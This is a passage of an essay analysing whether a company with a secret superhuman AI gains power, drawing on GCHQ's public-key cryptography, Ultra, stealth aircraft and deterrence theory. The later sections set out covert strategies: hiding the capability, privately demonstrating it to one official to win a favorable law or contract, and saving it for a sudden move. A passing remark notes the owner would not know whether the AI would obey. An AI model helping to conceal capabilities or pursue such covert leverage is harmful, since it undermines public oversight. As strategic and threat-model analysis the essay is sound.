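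A government or company can reveal what a technology does while keeping secret how it works. According to Green and Long, the United States let the Soviets see in the 1980s that its stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding them false information about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure. AI companies did something similar in 2026, without the deception, when they published proofs that showed what their unreleased models could do but said little about how they had trained them. Revealing a technology may also help it spread, a danger that Allison, Herzog and colleagues debate in *Correspondence* (2020). This can take very little information, since a rumor that someone had solved the Navier–Stokes problem was enough to start the project that led to OpenAI's proof.

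Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, cites Henry Kissinger's formula that deterrence equals capability times will times the opponent's belief in both. If the opponent has never heard of the capability, belief is zero, so deterrence is also zero, however good the AI is.

### GCHQ and public-key cryptography

Even a perfectly kept secret can lose its value if somebody else makes the same discovery. This happened to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency and the successor to Bletchley Park.

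With an ordinary cipher, two people have to share a secret key before they can exchange messages safely. Delivering keys was expensive and risky, especially for an army with thousands of radios. In 1970 James Ellis at GCHQ showed that people could, in principle, communicate securely without sharing a key first. In public-key cryptography, as it is now called, the receiver has two related keys and publishes one. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the receiver's private key can decrypt it.

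Ellis didn't have a practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. It works because two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but extremely hard to recover from their product. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send. GCHQ kept all three results secret and seems to have made little use of them at first, partly because computers were still too slow.

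| Discovery | At GCHQ | In public | Years of exclusive knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of a public key | 1970 | 1976 | 6 |
| A method using large primes | 1973 | 1977 | 4 |
| Agreeing on a key in the open | 1974 | 1976 | 2 |

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the first and third, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found the second, all without a leak from GCHQ. The researchers in America became famous, and their methods later protected much of the world's internet traffic. GCHQ didn't publicly acknowledge its own work until 1997, and for the last 20 years before that, the secret hid little more than the fact that GCHQ had been first.

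IBM's secret attack on ciphers such as DES stayed exclusive for about 16 years, much longer than GCHQ's secret, so GCHQ's experience doesn't show how long such secrets typically last. But IBM used its secret to strengthen a cipher, while GCHQ mostly waited. If an AI company waited as GCHQ did, its rivals would probably catch up in much less than four years, since their own AI would be helping them.

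### Whether an idle AI gives its owner power

The first premise of the exposure argument was that a hidden capability gives its owner power only through use. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, a secret is worth zero only if its owner will never use it. A secret that its owner might use later is already valuable, so the model does not support the premise.

In *Power* (1987), the political theorist Peter Morriss warned against two mistakes. One is to confuse having power with exercising it. A judge has the power to send people to prison even on days when the court is closed. The other is to confuse power with the things that give people power. Someone can own a gun without being able to use it. The skipper who has found a secret shoal and leaves it alone can still fill the hold tomorrow, but only if the boat works and no other crew gets there first.

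A company can also plan around a capability without using it. Texas Gulf Sulphur profited from its ore before mining any, because it knew what the land was worth and the landowners didn't. A company with a secret superhuman AI could sign long contracts for computing power, refuse to sell shares cheaply or drop research that the AI would soon make obsolete. Some of these decisions would appear in its accounts, but AI companies already buy all the computing power they can, so one more contract would hardly stand out.

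Ultra shows how much knowledge can improve a plan. In May 1944 the Allies learned from it that the Germans were sending reinforcements to Normandy, and they changed their plans for one of the landing beaches in time. Hinsley writes that their estimate of the 58 German divisions in the west was correct in all but two respects that mattered. Britain was using its codebreakers to learn this, so Ultra was never unused. But the enemy couldn't observe the planning, and the advantage became visible only when the troops landed.

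A secret AI can't strengthen a threat while nobody knows about it, but it can make a later threat much stronger. The company could demonstrate it privately to one official and ask for a favorable law or a large contract. That official would then believe in the AI, which is what Kissinger's formula requires, while everyone else remained unaware. The company might also bargain harder without mentioning the AI, because it would know it could do well without an agreement, and the other side would notice only that the company was stubborn.

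The company could also save the AI for one sudden move. Stealth would matter much less if the company could secure its advantage in a few days, even if outsiders could work out the cause within months. It could publish a stolen plan or release a much better product in a day, but many kinds of power take longer to exercise. In financial markets, its own trades would still move prices against it, and the earlier estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion was for a whole year of trading. Building factories or displacing established competitors would take years.

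An unused AI might also be less useful than its owner expects. Holmes notes that a weapon its users have never practiced with tends to perform badly, and may not work at all. A company that had never given its AI a real task would know little about what it could do or whether it would obey. The company could find out by testing, but tests are a limited form of use and can go wrong, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. After OpenAI stopped using its prototype, it still had the model but was less able to use it than a list of the model's abilities would suggest.

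Outsiders can't learn much about this kind of power from a quiet period. Axelrod and Iliev warn potential victims against judging their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may be waiting for something more important. A company with an idle superhuman AI would have the same revenue, products and papers as one without it.
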